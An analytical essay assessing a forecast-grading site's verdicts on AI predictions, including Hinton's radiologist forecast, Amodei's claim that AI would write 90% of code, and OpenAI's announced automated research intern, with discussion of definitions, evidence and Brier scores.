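The AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's predictions, which removes the incentive to be lenient. By its 4 September 2026 issue, it had settled only five of its eleven entries, with one hit and four misses. The 95% interval for that hit rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so we can conclude almost nothing about how reliable such predictions are. The site also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

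Three of the six open entries are rated as on track and three as pending, and none of them are counted. Leaving them out is right, because an entry such as "Turing test passed by 2029" can look on track for years and still fail.

An outside grader also has to turn a loose remark into a rule, and the rule may not match what the person predicted. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". The site's test was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it scored the forecast a miss, citing growth in their number from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is good evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the software read scans better than they did, which is what he had forecast. He may well have been wrong about that too.

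The site's two AI checkers can't catch such a mismatch, because they apply the same rule.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Another of the ledger's four misses is a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 10 March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He said people would still have to specify what the programs should do. The first deadline, six months after the speech, was 10 September 2025.

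Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and listeners mostly took him to mean all code. That October, he defended the prediction, saying it had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. On that reading, he was right about the places that had adopted the tools fastest, and the rest of the world would follow.

The best evidence against this defence comes from Anthropic. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its main programs in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share had reached 90%, Anthropic would presumably have said so. May 2026 was eight months after the first deadline and two months after the date for "essentially all".

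Both statements can be true if they refer to different sets of code. Suppose an AI writes 9,000 lines and people write 1,000, and programmers merge 3,000 of the AI's lines and all of the people's. The AI wrote 90% of all the lines but only 75% of the merged ones. Or suppose a fifth of a company's code comes from teams in which AI writes 95%, and AI writes 50% of the rest. AI then writes 59% of the company's code, even though its share in some teams is above 90%.

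| What "90% of the code" means | Status for September 2025 |
|---|---|
| All code written anywhere | Missed |
| All code merged at Anthropic | Very probably missed |
| Code written by some teams at Anthropic and its customers | Reported by Amodei, not confirmed |

No reliable count of all the world's code exists, but the ledger's verdict is right for the ordinary reading of Amodei's sentence. A company that builds these tools and uses them heavily reported just over 80% in May 2026, so a worldwide share of 90% eight months earlier isn't credible. Amodei still deserves some credit for the direction, since few people predicted such a large rise, from a few percent to more than 80% in little over a year. But a dated forecast that comes true late is a miss, as with the *State of AI Report*.

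He also gave no probability, so the prediction has no Brier score. A listener who took the prediction in its ordinary sense and gave it a 70% chance of coming true would score 0.49.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI made its own dated forecast in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might miss these goals, and he didn't give a test for whether it had met them.

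On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

This definition is modest and sensible, because human interns also work on tasks that someone else has chosen and ask for help. OpenAI can also point out that its own researchers are best placed to know whether the system saves them days of work.

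But OpenAI set the goal, built the system, chose the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. How much this weakens OpenAI's result depends on what the hours measure. If they are the agents' running time, the tasks could have taken a person several days, as the definition requires. If they are the time a person would need, the tasks were much shorter than the definition requires, and the agents still needed help with most of those they completed.

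The closest outside evidence, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), is mixed. The study tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the study covered open-ended questions, had only two cases and used earlier models. If anything, it suggests that agents are better at carrying out a plan than at judging the results, which would fit an intern working under close supervision.

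Outsiders could test the claim with fairly modest resources. They could collect 40 well-defined tasks that had each taken a skilled researcher two to four days, fix the amount of help in advance, and have researchers grade the results without knowing whether a person or the system had produced them. The definition includes no required success rate, so the testers would have to choose one, such as 50% or 80%. With 40 tasks, a measured success rate near 50% would be accurate to within about 15 percentage points.

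Until an outside test supports the claim, it is reported but not confirmed. A forecast that OpenAI would announce an AI research intern by the end of September 2026 resolves Yes, and someone who gave it 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16. A forecast that OpenAI would have such a system by then is still open. At 60%, it would score 0.16 if an outside test supports the claim and 0.36 if it doesn't.
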